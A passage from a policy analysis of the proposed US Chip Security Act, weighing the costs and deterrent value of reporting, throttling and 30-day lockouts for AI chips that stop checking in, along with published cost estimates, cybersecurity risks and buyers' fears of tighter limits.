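A lockout after 30 days deprives smugglers of an average of 873 days of use per diverted chip. If they take 50 of every 10,000 chips a year, as in the earlier example, they lose $3.1 million worth of computing. If a dollar of diverted computing counts the same as a dollar lost by honest users, the lock is worthwhile only when the yearly chance of a permanent lockout is below about 1 in 220. A regulator that considers diverted computing ten times as harmful could accept a chance of about 1 in 22.

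If the lock is weak and evaders defeat it nine times in ten, the benefit is only a ninth as large, and the acceptable chance of a permanent lockout falls to about 1 in 2,000. Honest operators won't try to defeat the lock, so they bear the full outage risk even when it is weak.

If the lock is strong, early reports followed by a lockout after about 30 days offer the best balance between deterrence and outage risk on these figures. If experts expect well-funded attackers to defeat the lock easily, reporting alone is probably the better rule until a stronger lock is available, although the weaker lock could still deter small resellers.

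### What have others estimated?

Published estimates mostly cover the cost of checking chips, rather than the cost of what happens after a lapse. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version of the bill the House committee approved in March would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Most of this would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees to write rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Those duties don't include visiting data centers whose chips stop checking in, which a staged response would require.

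CBO also expects private companies to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information to the government under one part of the bill. That figure excludes anything a company must do to get or keep an export license, so it is little help in estimating the cost of building a lock. CBO expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties, which could mean that p will stay low, though a rule that deterred smugglers well would also lead to few penalties.

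IAPS estimated that a software-only location check would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even the higher estimate for the landmark servers, up to $12.5 million a year, is less than the $15.1 million one cluster would lose in a 21-day lockout. The choice of response could therefore affect total cost more than the choice of checking system.

Avellar and Grunewald nearly provide an expert ranking, but they compare ways of verifying chips rather than responses to a lapse. They argue that a check evaders can beat may still be useful if it makes evasion more costly. They would start with cheap delay checks and inspect only after an anomaly. That order fits a staged response well, but BIS would need the staff to carry it out. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would close its resource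 gap.

CSIS would instead strengthen BIS's investigations, regulate access to cloud computing and encourage voluntary verification before requiring anything on the chip. In terms of the formula, it would rather raise p than lower R.

The June 2026 text published by the House Rules Committee would require Commerce, in its assessment of possible improvements, to analyze each method's cost, its effect on performance, any new vulnerabilities and its likely effect on diversion. Commerce would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale, and that estimate could replace the guess for c.

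### Is the staged response too complicated?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) also objected to the Chip Security Act's "complex, costly, and unproven security features". In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with the industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, before writing new requirements. The objection applies more strongly to a four-stage response than to a simple reporting duty, because each stage needs its own rules, tests and appeals.

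The objection is strongest against the throttling stage. Slowing chips to 70% of full speed between day 7 and day 30 removes only about six more days of work from a diverted chip. With 50 diverted chips a year, that is about $22,000 of computing, while the same stage costs an honest cluster $300,000 a year on average. Even if diverted computing is weighted ten times as heavily, the cost exceeds the benefit. With that same weighting, the stage becomes worthwhile at 500 diverted chips a year.

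A country with little diversion could therefore drop throttling and keep the alert, the report and the lockout. The verification service can handle the alert and the report without changes to the chip, so the chip would need only an offline licence and a way to enforce it. The alert would still warn operators, and no training run would slow down because of one lapsed server.

### More code to attack

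Every added feature gives attackers something new to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American and allied customers use the same chips as the buyers the bill is meant to monitor. An attacker who found a flaw in the location system could learn where the US military keeps its chips.

How much harm a flaw could do depends on what the code controls. Someone who breaks into a reporting tool that can't control the GPU might steal or falsify data but couldn't use the tool to stop the chip, whereas lockout code is designed to be able to stop it. Lockout reduces R the most, but it is also the most dangerous feature if it has a flaw, and adding a report or a grace period doesn't change that.

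A chipmaker could limit the damage by leaving the lock out of firmware for chips that stay in the United States, which the June text wouldn't cover anyway. This would protect an American hospital but not one in Japan, and the chipmaker would have to maintain and test two versions of the firmware. A government could also start with a small number of exported chips and have paid outside researchers attack them before relying on the lock more widely.

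### Would a 30-day limit stay at 30 days?

Buyers also have reason to fear that a government will tighten a limit once it exists. Building a lock takes years, but a government could shorten its grace period just by changing a rule. The 2025 U.S. Senate bill would have had Commerce look for mechanisms that served "any national security or foreign policy objective" it considered appropriate. The June 2026 text dropped that phrase but would have Commerce reconsider its requirements every year for three years after the first assessment.

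Some supporters of chip controls want this flexibility. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that because researchers can't foresee every use governments might have for these tools, they should develop options that governments can adopt later. That is a sensible approach to research, but a foreign buyer could reasonably see it as a warning that governments may later use the tools in new ways.

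CSIS compares the problem to the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from purchases, partly because of concern about US control through the jet's software and partly because of rising costs. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is a closer example, because it went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds in less than a year.

A reporting-only rule wouldn't remove this fear, since a later law could add a lock to new chips, but it would make tightening slower and more visible. If a government does include a lock, it could write the 30-day minimum into law instead of leaving it to an agency. Regulators could also issue licences at least 30 days before chips need them, so that a change in policy couldn't stop a data center overnight. Buyers could ask for a contract that requires the seller to buy the chips back at an agreed price if the grace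 period falls below 30 days. A chipmaker would probably charge extra for that promise, and buyers could judge from the size of the charge how likely it thought a tighter limit was.
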